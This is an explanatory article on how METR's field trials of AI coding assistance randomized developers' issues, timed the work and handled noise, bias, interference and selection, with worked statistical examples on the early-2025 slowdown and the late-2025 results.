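# Randomly Assigning Issues and Timing the Work in Field Trials of AI Coding Assistance

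## What happens in a trial that randomizes issues, and what have such trials found?

Field trials of AI coding assistance measure how AI tools change the time software developers need for their ordinary work. In one design, each developer lists real tasks from their own project, researchers randomly decide whether the developer may use AI on each task, and they compare how long the two groups of tasks took. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has run the two main trials of this kind. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR began the second in August 2025 with 57 developers. Its estimates suggest a speedup, but METR (2026) considers them unreliable.

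Both trials tested tools that are now at least a year old, and the tools have changed quickly since. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with the company's older Opus 4.6. The percentages from 2025 are therefore mostly out of date. The method is still relevant, because anyone measuring how current tools affect real work has to decide which work to include, how to assign it and how to time it.

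### Earlier evidence

METR studies programmers' speed because AI tools that make programmers much faster may also speed up work on the next AI systems. It wants to know when that feedback loop begins to matter.

Much of the evidence available at the start of 2025 came from artificial tasks. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked them to write the same small program, a toy web server. Among those who finished, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as one types, took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a longer task inside the company's own systems in the summer of 2024. They estimated that AI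 reduced the time taken by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

A set task makes timing easy because everyone does the same thing, but it leaves out much of what is distinctive about a maintainer's work. The freelancers started from a bare skeleton of a program, and the Google engineers had never seen the files they had to edit. Someone who has maintained a project for five years has knowledge of it that an AI tool lacks, so the tool could help them less, or not at all.

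Other researchers studied real work but counted output. In a pooled analysis of three field experiments, which Paradis and colleagues discuss, Cui and colleagues found that developers with Copilot produced 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But AI can inflate such counts. A developer may split the same work into more pieces, or accept wordier code that does the same job, and the count rises without more getting done. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gives a related reason for caution. It examined records from 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity without an equal rise in software output. Where firms adopted AI agents, which carry out longer stretches of work on their own, code review became a bottleneck.

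To avoid both problems, METR had developers define real work before anyone knew whether AI would be available for it, and then timed that work.

### Repositories, issues and pull requests

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. The projects in METR's trials are open source, so anyone may read the code and propose changes. Contributors keep a list of issues, which are defined pieces of work still to be done, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. One issue in pandas, a popular Python library for handling data, was a report that a function was returning correlations well above 1, which is mathematically impossible.

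The developer who takes up an issue changes the code and submits the change as a pull request. For the pandas bug, the change forced the results back into the range from −1 to 1. In code review, another contributor, often one of the maintainers who run the project, reads and tests the proposed code and may ask for changes. The pandas reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix. Once the developer has dealt with the comments, a maintainer merges the pull request into the repository and closes the issue. Some projects merge changes with hardly any review.

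### One issue in the early-2025 trial

The repositories in the early-2025 trial were on average about ten years old and held more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. One participant was the sole active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates most of a web browser in JavaScript. Before starting, this developer listed 19 tasks that each looked likely to take two hours or less. One was to find out why a test sometimes ran for more than 70 seconds.

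Each entry on a developer's list had a short description and two forecasts of how long the issue would take, one without AI and one with the best use of AI that the developer could make. The developer then sent the list to METR, which flipped a simulated fair coin for each issue to decide whether AI was allowed. For 25 issues early in the trial, METR used a different random scheme, which it soon dropped. On an AI-allowed issue, the developer could use any AI tools as much as seemed helpful, or none. On an AI-disallowed issue, the developer could not use generative AI. The slow test was assigned to the AI-allowed group.

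METR supplied Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, to developers who did not already have it, and gave everyone a short training session. Most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models. The developers chose the order of their issues, recorded their screens, and received $150 an hour.

The developers also recorded how long they worked on each issue before the pull request was ready for review, and how long they spent on any further work the review required. Only active time counted, so if a reviewer replied after three days and the corrections took 20 minutes, the developer added 20 minutes. The issue's completion time was the sum of the two.

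The jsdom maintainer had estimated 30 minutes for the slow test. With AI allowed, it took 4 hours and 7 minutes and led to five pull requests. A bug fix on the same list, with AI disallowed, took 6 minutes against an estimate of 20. AI may have wasted much of the time spent on the slow test, or the work might have taken even longer without it. We can't tell from this one issue, because the developer can't solve it afresh under the other condition. Estimating AI's effect requires averaging over many such issues.

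### The measured quantity

The result of a trial is a single percentage:

S = (mean time with AI allowed ÷ mean time with AI disallowed) − 1

A plus sign means that developers took longer when they could use AI (a slowdown), and a minus sign means a speedup. For example, suppose issues take 100 minutes on average with AI disallowed. S is then +19% if they take 119 minutes with AI allowed, and −20% if they take 80.

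S is lopsided because it measures the change in time rather than speed. Working twice as fast halves the time and gives −50%, while working half as fast doubles the time and gives +100%. A claim of "three times as fast" corresponds to −67%. Peng and colleagues measured a 55.8% fall in time, so S was −55.8%, and the programmers with Copilot were about 2.3 times as fast as those without it. S also describes the effect of *allowing* AI, so the AI-allowed average includes issues on which developers chose not to use it.

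A measured S can miss the true effect through noise or through bias. Noise is the work of chance. Issues vary greatly in length, and coin flips can put a few more of the long ones into one group. This happened in the early-2025 trial. Going by the forecasts that developers had made beforehand, the AI-allowed issues would have taken 116 minutes on average without AI, and the AI-disallowed issues 106. The standard deviations of those forecasts, a measure of their spread, were 80 and 63 minutes, and the groups contained 136 and 110 issues. The typical gap that luck alone produces between two such groups is

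√(80²/136 + 63²/110) ≈ 9 minutes,

so a gap of this size is what one should expect from a fair coin. Luck of this kind has no preferred direction, and it shrinks as issues accumulate: with four times as many, the typical gap would be half as large.

Bias pushes the result in the same direction every time, and more data does not reduce it. Suppose that AI has no effect and every issue takes 100 minutes, but developers forget to log ten minutes whenever they use AI. S would then be −10% whether the trial had 200 issues or 20,000.

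Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval around an estimate. If they could rerun an unbiased trial many times and compute an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval reflects only noise, so a badly biased trial with enough issues will produce a narrow interval around a wrong number.

### What METR found in early 2025

The developers completed 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed issues. METR's estimate of S was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The plain ratio of the two averages would give +34%, but METR's estimate is lower because its regression adjusts for the longer forecasts in the AI-allowed group. The interval barely excludes zero, and a slowdown too small to notice fits the data about as well as one of more than a third. METR estimated that three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI allowed.

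METR then examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five: the developers expected too much of the tools, they knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the repositories were large and complex, the models lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge, and much of the AI's output was not good enough to use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. METR treats these findings as suggestive because the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately. It also stresses that the result need not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time.

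The slowdown contradicted the average forecasts of both the developers and outside experts. Before assignment, the developers' forecasts for each issue implied an S of −24%. After the trial, METR asked each developer for one overall estimate, and these averaged −20%. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions, and their forecasts were further off, averaging −39% and −38%. For an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' estimate after the trial corresponds to 80 minutes with AI, and the measured effect corresponds to 119 minutes.

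This gap helps explain how a slowdown was possible. Developers did not have to use AI on AI-allowed issues. A developer who cared only about time and noticed that the tools were slowing the work would have stopped using them, and S would have stayed near zero. METR suggests that the developers did not notice. Some may also have been willing to work more slowly if the work was more comfortable. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Several said that work with AI took less effort, though others felt no difference. The jsdom maintainer found it more fun to get an agent to do repetitive work than to do it by hand, but doubted that it was faster.

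The developers overestimated how much AI would help overall, but they were right about where it would help most. On issues where they had forecast savings of a third or more, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings fell. People can also underestimate the benefit. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment guessed that the tool raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain.

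Reported gains have since grown much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI tools tripled their speed, which would be an S of −67%. The median estimate of the change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier gap in mind. The tools of 2026 are far better than those of early 2025, so a large part of the reported gain may be real, but the early-2025 result is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of its size.

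### What METR found in late 2025

METR's follow-up used the same basic procedure with a wider pool of developers. Ten of the 57 had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and newer. Together, the developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

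Becker, Rush and colleagues published METR's results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR estimated S at −18% for the ten returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new developers (interval −15% to +9%). An outside reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of about 6% over the whole sample.

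Both of METR's intervals include zero, so noise alone could account for either estimate. The change among returning developers is more striking, but it is based on ten people. The original group was 19% slower with AI, and the members who returned appear 18% faster. METR thinks the late-2025 figures probably understate the true speedup, mainly because developers who expected a lot from AI declined to take part or did not submit the issues they least wanted to do without it.

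## Why randomize issues instead of developers, and what must hold for it to work?

A simpler trial would randomize developers, with one group using AI and the other working without it, as Paradis and colleagues did at Google with 48 engineers in each group. METR also randomized people in its November 2026 pilot, where it randomly assigned the AI model each participant used. In its two field trials, METR randomized issues instead, so every developer worked under both conditions. This made a trial with only 16 developers precise enough to be informative. But randomizing issues works only if the condition of one issue does not change the time spent on the others, which is hard to guarantee when one person does all the issues in the same repository.

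### The gain in precision

Developers differ greatly in speed. The Google engineers' times on the same task ranged from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes. In a trial that randomizes people, chance may put more of the fast developers in one group, which mixes their speed with the effect of AI. When researchers randomize issues, each developer works both with and without AI. A fast developer then shortens the average in both conditions, so most of the difference in speed between developers cancels out.

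METR analyzes the logarithm of completion time, which turns ratios into differences. A difference of 0.1 on this scale means that one time is about 1.1 times the other, and a difference of 0.4 means about 1.5 times. As an illustration, suppose that developers' average times vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a trial gives AI to eight developers and withholds it from another eight. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate, is then at least

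√(0.4²/8 + 0.4²/8) = 0.2,

however many issues each developer completes. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors to either side, so a measured slowdown of 19% would have an interval from −20% to +76%. The interval in the early-2025 trial, from +2% to +39%, implies a standard error of about 0.08. To match that by randomizing people with the same spread, METR would have needed about 100 developers.

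The real gain was probably smaller than in this illustration, because a trial that randomized developers could also use forecasts to adjust for some developers bringing longer issues than others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that after this adjustment, differences between developers explained little of the remaining variation. METR (2026) still expects that randomizing developers would make an effect harder to detect, though it is considering doing so to address other problems.

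Differences between developers also don't cancel completely, because coin flips do not give each developer an equal number of issues in both conditions. One developer completed nine AI-allowed issues and two AI-disallowed ones, and another completed 12 and five. If the first developer happened to be slow, that would raise the average time for AI-allowed issues more than for AI-disallowed ones. To check for this, Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each developer and got a similar result.

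### Defining the issues before the coin flip

Suppose developers could decide what counts as an issue after learning whether AI is allowed. A developer might split a three-hour feature into three one-hour issues when AI is allowed, but submit it as one issue when it isn't. The average time per issue would be 60 minutes with AI and 180 without, so S would be −67% even though AI saved no time. Merging work would have the opposite effect, making AI look slow if a developer combines five small fixes into one issue when using it.

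Developers could also choose work to suit the condition. Someone who knows that AI will be allowed on the next issue may pick repetitive tests and save a subtle bug for when AI isn't allowed. The two groups of issues would then contain different kinds of work, so a difference in their times would be weak evidence of AI's effect.

METR's developers listed their issues before assignment, so each listed issue was one unit of comparison. For instance, the five pull requests from the jsdom maintainer's slow test all belonged to one AI-allowed issue. Some developers added issues during the trial, which does no harm as long as they describe each one before learning its condition.

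Describing issues in advance fixes which ones enter the comparison, but not exactly how much work each one involves. About half of the issues had no formal entry in the project's own records and existed only on a list for the trial. METR told developers to keep their descriptions short, and a developer can do more or less work on an issue and still fit a short description.

### How METR assigned the issues

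Each developer in the early-2025 trial had to list at least ten issues, totaling 20 to 40 hours of work if possible. METR assigned the issues to conditions in batches, so developers knew the condition of every issue in a batch before they started on it.

The scheme that METR dropped after 25 issues was block randomization, which sorts similar units into small groups and divides each group evenly between the conditions, so that chance cannot put most of the hard ones on one side. METR hoped to gain precision this way, but the developers' lists of issues were too short for it. When Becker and colleagues exclude those 25 issues, their estimate of the slowdown changes only from 19% to 20%.

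Of the 246 completed issues, 136 (55%) were AI-allowed and 110 (45%) were AI-disallowed. A fair coin would put 123 in each group on average, with a typical departure of √246/2, or about 8. The actual departure was 13, and about one fair trial in ten would produce a split at least this uneven (p = 0.10). An uneven split does not by itself bias a comparison of averages, and this one reduces precision by less than 1%. However, the count covers only completed issues. The same split could also arise if developers abandoned more AI-disallowed issues than AI-allowed ones, and that could bias the comparison.

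### The no-interference assumption

Comparing the averages of the two groups assumes that each issue has only two possible completion times, one with AI allowed and one with AI disallowed. If the time also depends on whether AI is allowed on other issues, then an issue belonging to a developer with 19 issues could in principle take a different time under each of the 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible assignments. Statisticians call the assumption that rules this out "no interference", and it is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

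The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht argued in *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025) that the assumption fails in METR's early-2025 trial. Developers chose the order of their issues, and order affects how long the work takes because developers get better at using a new tool with practice and slow down when they are tired. Recht concluded that the trial cannot yield a precise estimate of the effect and that its error bars are not credible. He also objected to calling it a "randomized controlled trial", because the same 16 people worked in both conditions, with no separate control group.

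The objection to the name is the weaker one. Medical researchers also run trials in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, often with a gap between them so that the first can wear off. METR could not copy this gap, because developers remember what they learn about the code from one day to the next.

The objection about order is serious, but some order effects don't bias the result. Suppose a developer's last issue of the day always takes 20% longer. If that issue's condition is unrelated to its place in the day, the extra time falls on AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues alike. It adds noise, which the confidence interval already accounts for. Tiredness causes bias only if an issue's condition influences when the developer does it or affects the developer's work on the next issue.

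Recht also objected that METR's statistical model applies the same percentage change to every developer. But because issues were randomly assigned, comparing the two groups still estimates the average effect, even if AI speeds up some issues and slows down others. The simple summary that Recht would accept, the mean and spread of the times in each condition, also shows a slowdown, with a mean time 34% higher in the AI condition.

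Recht asked METR to release each issue's time, condition and developer. METR has since published its data, and the statistician Alex Reinhart (2025) offers a version for students in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*. The student version contains forecasts, conditions and times, but not the date or order of the work, so it can be used to repeat METR's main comparison but not to test for an effect of completion order.

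### Choosing the order after seeing the conditions

The order in which developers work on issues could create a false slowdown. Becker and colleagues give the example of developers who prefer to do AI-disallowed issues when they have the most energy, and so more often do AI-allowed issues when they are tired. Order could also make AI look better than it is, since developers who dislike working without AI might put those issues off until the end of the day.

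The size of the bias depends on how strongly developers sort their work and how much the timing affects how long issues take. Suppose AI has no effect, and every issue takes 100 minutes when the developer is fresh and 120 when tired. If developers are tired for 60% of the AI-allowed issues and 40% of the AI-disallowed ones, the averages are 112 and 108 minutes, and S is about +4%. To produce the measured +19% with the same sorting, issues would have to take two and a half times as long when the developer is tired. Order alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, but a bias of a few percentage points still matters because the interval starts at +2%.

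METR has little direct evidence on whether developers ordered their issues by condition (AI allowed or not). No developer reported doing so, but METR did not observe their whole working days and does not rule it out. The order in which the jsdom maintainer worked is public, and six of the nine AI-allowed issues were among the first ten of the 19. Chance could easily produce that result for one developer. The same list for all 16 developers would show whether one condition tended to come first.

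METR could have removed the problem by also randomizing the order of the issues. It told developers in its recruitment text that it would do so "slightly", but it dropped the idea and informed them before they started. A fixed order would have made the trial less like ordinary work, in which maintainers choose whatever seems most urgent or appealing.

### Carrying knowledge from one issue to the next

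METR asked for projects with "relatively independent" pieces of work, but it also asked developers to break large issues into pieces of two hours or less, which tends to produce closely related pieces. For example, the jsdom maintainer split one unfinished feature, support for some basic SVG graphics elements, into two issues, and one was AI-allowed while the other was AI-disallowed. The maintainer's first four issues all concerned the part of jsdom that reads web addresses. The first two were AI-disallowed and the next two AI-allowed, so anything the maintainer relearned about that code during the first two could carry over to the next two.

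If the coin decides which of two related issues gets AI, and the developer does not arrange them by condition, this kind of help is as likely to benefit one group as the other. It can still give a misleading answer to someone who wants to know what happens when developers use AI for everything. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an issue takes 100 minutes without AI. AI saves ten minutes on the issue itself, but because the developer has read less of the code, the next issue takes ten minutes longer, whatever its condition. In the trial, about half of all issues follow an AI-allowed one, so both averages include five extra minutes:

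- AI-allowed: 90 + 5 = 95 minutes
- AI-disallowed: 100 + 5 = 105 minutes

S is about −10%, but a developer who always used AI would take 90 + 10 = 100 minutes per issue, the same as one who never used it, so the saving measured in the trial would disappear if AI were allowed on every issue.

Knowledge gained from AI can also be useful later. One developer told METR that Cursor had found a helper function for tests that the developer had not known about. The developer can now use that function without AI. This makes later AI-disallowed issues faster too, so the comparison understates AI's benefit. METR did not measure either effect. Both seem likely to be modest for developers who already knew their repositories well, but they could be larger in unfamiliar code.

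Practice with the AI tools, by contrast, mainly helps later AI-allowed issues, so the measured effect is worse than the effect for an experienced user. To check for this, Becker and colleagues excluded each developer's early AI-allowed issues, up to the first eight, and found a similar slowdown. But the strictest version of this check uses little data. By METR's count of issues per developer, only 29 AI-allowed issues from nine developers remain after the first eight are excluded.

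METR also compared issues by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor and saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, another developer told METR that they had misreported their hours and had actually spent more than 100. This developer was slower with AI, and adding their issues brings the estimated effect of AI for the group with more than 50 hours to roughly zero. The trial therefore can't show whether much more practice would have turned the slowdown into a speedup.

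### Working on several issues at once

Developers in the early-2025 trial sometimes had more than one issue in progress. While an AI tool works on one issue, a developer may switch to another where AI is not allowed. The interruptions can make the second issue take longer, which makes AI look better than it is. But if the developer counts the wait as time spent on the first issue, AI looks worse than it is.

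Both effects were probably small at the time. In the screen recordings that METR analyzed, developers working on AI-allowed issues spent only about 4% of their time waiting for output, which left few gaps to fill with other work. The jsdom maintainer worked on one issue at a time. By late 2025, agents could work alone for longer, and some developers told METR that they did unrelated tasks while an agent worked and found it hard to say how long each had taken. METR considers the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

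Overlap matters even when developers record their time perfectly, because some of the benefit of agents comes from running many at once. The jsdom maintainer, who was allowed to use AI on nine of 19 issues, later wrote that the most productive approach would be to run all nine in parallel and move between them to review the results. An issue-level trial disallows AI on about half of a developer's issues, which halves the work available for parallel agents. It may therefore understate the speedup for someone who can use agents on every issue, and this bias will grow as agents need less supervision.

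### From 16 developers to developers in general

Even with no interference, researchers can use the 246 issues to answer two different questions. The first is whether allowing AI made a difference on these issues for these 16 people, and random assignment is enough to answer it. The confidence interval then describes how much the estimate could have changed if the random assignment had come out differently. It makes sense to treat the issues as separate units because METR assigned them separately.

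The other question is how AI affects experienced open-source developers in general. For this question, 15 issues from one person are less informative than 15 issues from 15 people. If AI suits a particular developer badly, it will tend to slow all of that developer's issues, and an analysis that treats them as independent counts the same bad fit many times. Reinhart raises this point for students working with the data, and asks whether a model should let the effect of AI vary by developer.

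A rough formula shows the consequence. Let τ be the standard deviation of AI's true effect across developers, on the log scale. With 16 developers who contribute equally, the standard error for developers in general is about

√(0.08² + τ²/16).

If AI has the same effect on everyone, τ is zero and the standard error remains 0.08. If τ is 0.3, a hypothetical but not extreme value, the standard error rises to 0.11 and the interval around the 19% slowdown widens to between −4% and +48%. The interval reaches zero when τ is only about 0.17. More issues from the same developers would reduce the first term but not the second. The second term is also somewhat larger in practice, because the developers completed between two and 28 issues each and the eight busiest completed two-thirds of the total.

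Becker and colleagues used the narrower interval for their main result. They argue that grouping the errors by developer is not necessarily right when researchers assign issues individually and do not choose the developers at random, though it would be appropriate if one treated the 16 developers as a random sample. Standard errors that allow for similarity among one developer's issues came out about the same. A two-stage bootstrap, which repeatedly draws developers at random from the 16 and then issues from each, gave a somewhat wider interval. These checks make a drastic error unlikely, but 16 developers are too few to measure the variation between developers well, and a standard error only about one-eighth larger would bring zero into the interval.

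METR's estimates for individual developers are too noisy to show that AI's effect varied among them. Each estimate rests on a handful of issues, and one developer completed just one in each condition. METR estimates that 12 of the 16 developers (75%) took longer with AI allowed, which implies that AI made the other four faster. But if AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, noise would still make about five appear faster, so these four are no evidence that AI helped anyone. The count is modest evidence that AI affected at least some developers, because if it had affected none, 12 or more would appear slower in only about 4% of trials.

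The late-2025 trial, with 57 developers, is better suited to finding differences between people. TFD fitted a model that estimates a separate effect for each developer and pulls the estimates toward the common average. The average speedup was 7%, and the largest individual speedup was 25%. AI seems to help some developers more than others, but the trial does not establish by how much because TFD did not calculate how uncertain these figures are.

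A new trial would also differ in its projects, tools and procedures. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* therefore treats the early-2025 result as one draw from a range of possible trials. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows developers on average, depending on the assumed variation between trials. With variation typical of medical trials, one version gives a 95% range for the average effect from −29% to +70%; with variation typical of economic trials, the range can be as wide as −55% to +193%. These ranges depend heavily on the assumptions borrowed from other fields, because a single trial contains no information about how much trials differ.

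## Which issues and developers enter the trial, and who stays out?

METR randomly assigns issues to be AI-allowed or AI-disallowed only after a developer has joined the trial and submitted them. Random assignment makes the two groups of issues comparable, but it doesn't make them resemble the developer's other work, or the work of developers who never joined. If AI helps more on the work that stays out, the trial will understate AI's benefit. Researchers can't detect this error from the trial data, because the trial doesn't record times for issues that developers never submit.

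Some of this selection is deliberate. For the early-2025 trial, METR looked for developers active on mature projects through its professional networks, on Reddit and among the contributors to popular GitHub repositories. Of the 51 developers who filled in a survey of interest, METR chose about 20 who had contributed a lot to their repository and had time to take part. Several left early for reasons unrelated to the trial, leaving 16. The +19% therefore describes people who know a large codebase very well, and AI may have had unusually little to add for them.

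The trial also covers only part of a maintainer's job, because reviewing other people's code and discussing designs don't count as work on an issue. If a maintainer spends half the week on issues and AI cuts that time by 20%, the week's work shrinks by only 10%, unless AI also helps with the other half.

### The two-hour limit

Becker and colleagues asked developers for issues that would take at most two hours, and told them to break up anything longer. The written instructions were less strict: issues should ideally take less than four hours, and preferably two or less. Developers did not follow the two-hour limit strictly. In the AI-allowed group, their forecasts of the time needed without AI averaged 116 minutes with a standard deviation of 80, so some forecasts must have been well above two hours.

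The limit still affected which issues entered the trial. Developers told Becker and colleagues that the issues were standard work for their projects but smaller than usual. One described them as the same set of tasks, "sampled from the small end".

This could have made AI look better than it was. Small issues tend to have clear goals and touch few files, and AI tools generally do better on such work. One developer who used AI to reorganize code felt that the job was too big for it and that it had introduced as many errors as it fixed. If that experience was typical, AI would have slowed developers down more on larger issues.

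However, S compares a developer who may use AI with the same developer working without it, and experts are also at their best on small, clear issues. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a developer's expertise matters. For issues in the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with that type of work and how much reference material they would need. The slowdown was larger where they had more experience and where they needed less reference material. AI seemed more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when a programmer records a change), estimated that the issue would have taken three more hours without AI. If large issues lead developers into unfamiliar territory more often, the limit removed some of the work on which AI would have helped most. Becker and colleagues consider the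 net effect unclear.

Splitting a large issue into small ones also changes what the trial measures. To divide a feature into two-hour pieces, a developer has to work out the pieces and their dependencies, which is much of the design work, before the timing starts. A coin flip then assigns each piece separately. If a developer splits a 12-hour feature into six pieces, the chance that all six are AI-allowed is 1 in 64, so METR would rarely observe a developer handing the whole feature to an AI tool.

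### Small issues and current agents

In early 2025, few developers would have wanted to hand a whole feature over to AI. METR measures what models can do alone by their time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model may take much less. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, added in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their capabilities were getting harder to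 measure.

A maintainer's two hours can't be compared directly with a two-hour time horizon. METR explains that its task times are based on people who are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner, so an issue that takes its maintainer two hours may count as a much longer task on METR's scale. METR's tasks are also self-contained and scored automatically, whereas a maintainer's change has to satisfy reviewers and fit the project's conventions. Even allowing generously for these differences, agents can now attempt much larger tasks than a two-hour limit would allow.

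A limit of this kind would therefore probably hide some of AI's benefit today. Instructing an agent and checking what it did takes time even on a small issue. Suppose this takes 20 minutes on any issue, and the agent halves the rest of the developer's work. An issue that takes one hour without AI would then take 50 minutes, and S would be −17%. A ten-hour issue would take five hours and 20 minutes, and S would be −47%. A trial without ten-hour issues can't measure the real difference, which may be smaller than in this example because large changes take longer to check and their mistakes are harder to find.

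### What developers kept out of the late-2025 trial

METR chose the two-hour limit, but in the late-2025 trial developers themselves kept out some of the most relevant work. METR found that more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, even when they were paid for work they had chosen. One participant in the first trial, invited back for the second, was torn between wanting to help and liking to use AI, and others declined.

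Developers who joined could still withhold issues. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted some issues because they did not want to do them without AI. One held back issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, because it would be painful if random assignment ruled out AI. METR thinks developers had become more selective mainly because they expected more from AI, although METR had also cut their hourly pay.

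The trial is likely to lose the developers who expect the most from AI, along with the issues on which they expect it to save the most time, because participants must work without AI on about half of their issues. Developers who think little of AI give up nothing under this rule, since they may ignore AI even on the issues where it is allowed.

Some developers also told METR that agents had led them to attempt different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI. Their work outside the trial could shift toward such tasks, while they had reason to submit to the trial only issues they were willing to do without AI.

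### How far missing issues can move the result

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer has 100 issues that would all take equally long without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 0.9 times as long, and the other 30 take 0.3 times as long. The average over all 100 is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72,

so the true S is −28%. If the developer withholds the 30 issues on which AI helps most, the average over the remaining 70 is 0.9, and the trial gives −10%. The coin is fair and every time is accurate, but almost two-thirds of the saving is missing.

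More generally,

S for all work = (1 − w) × S for submitted work + w × S for withheld work,

where w is the share of the work that developers withhold, counted in the hours it would take without AI.

We cannot calculate w from METR's surveys, because the 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some issues, and each may have withheld only a few. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, w would be 10%, and the true S in the illustration would be −16% instead of −28%. METR judges that selection affected a minority of developers and issues, which limits the bias.

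However, a few long issues can make up a large share of the hours. In the participant's example, an issue takes two hours with AI and 20 without, so S is −90%. Suppose this developer withholds that issue and submits ten others that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it. The trial then gives −10%. Only one issue in 11 is missing, but it accounts for half of the hours without AI. All 11 would take 40 hours without AI and 20 with it, so S is −50%. A regression like METR's, which weights the percentage change on each issue equally regardless of the issue's length, would give about −26% if it included all 11.

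Counting all 18 hours saved on the long issue may also overstate the benefit of AI. Without AI, the developer might never have done the issue, because the feature was worth two hours of work but perhaps not 20. In that case, the benefit would be the value of the feature. Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey reported a larger gain in speed than in the value of their work, and they may have had such cases in mind.

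The formula also shows how much withheld issues could explain at most. AI can't reduce the time for an issue by more than 100%. TFD estimated S at −6% for the submitted issues. If developers had withheld 30% of their work, and AI could do all of it instantly, S for all their work would be

0.7 × (−6%) + 0.3 × (−100%) ≈ −34%.

The developers who took part would have had to withhold about 65% of their work for the effect to reach −67%, a threefold speedup. Withheld issues could therefore hide a substantial speedup among these developers, but probably not a threefold one. METR has no times for the developers who declined, so the effect among them could be almost anything.

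Selection can also hide improvements in AI. Suppose that in an earlier year, ten of the 100 issues took 0.3 times as long with AI and the other 90 took 0.9 times as long. The true S was −16%. If AI improves until 30 issues take 0.3 times as long, the true S becomes −28%. But if developers always withhold the issues on which AI helps most, the trial's estimate is −10% in both years. METR expects this problem to grow as AI improves. It may already affect the comparison between METR's two trials, because the later one probably lost more of the work that suits AI.

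### Is the late-2025 estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that its late-2025 estimate is likely a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. This holds only if AI saves more time on the withheld issues than on the submitted ones. The developers evidently expected that it would, but developers had badly misjudged AI before. In early 2025, they forecast a 24% time saving and took 19% longer. If their expectations were unrelated to the actual savings, the withheld issues would be a roughly ordinary sample, and withholding them would not bias S.

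The early-2025 data suggest that the developers' forecasts at least ranked the issues roughly correctly. When Becker and colleagues split the issues into three groups by forecast saving, the slowdown disappeared in the top group. The direction of the bias depends only on this ranking. In the illustration with 100 issues, suppose the 30 withheld issues actually take 0.6 times as long with AI, rather than the 0.3 times the developer expected. The true S is then −19%, still a larger speedup than the −10% from the submitted issues.

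The groups were small, and the ranking covers only issues that developers were willing to submit. Applying it to the issues they withheld is therefore an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

Developers may also have withheld issues for reasons other than time. The participants who spoke of pain, or of walking across a city, were partly describing how unpleasant the work would be. In the first trial, several developers found that work took less effort with AI, even though AI slowed them down on average. If some withheld issues were tedious and AI would have saved effort but little time on them, leaving them out would bias S less than METR supposes. But this explanation doesn't fit an issue that really would take 20 hours without AI and two with it.

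### The March 2026 reanalysis

TFD's reanalysis, published in March 2026, checks this with newer tools. It split the late-2025 issues by whether developers had forecast that AI would save at least 60 minutes. The estimated speedup was 12% for issues that met that threshold and 5% for the rest, compared with 6% overall. Developers again seem to have known roughly where AI would help more.

The difference is weak evidence, however. TFD chose the 60-minute cutoff after trying others, partly because higher cutoffs for the forecast saving produced larger differences in the estimated effect. TFD also gave no confidence intervals, so the difference could be noise. The first group also contains no short issues, because AI can save 60 minutes only on an issue that would take at least that long without it. AI may have helped more on longer work, whatever the developers expected. METR's grouping of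 the early-2025 issues largely avoids this problem because it uses the percentage saved.

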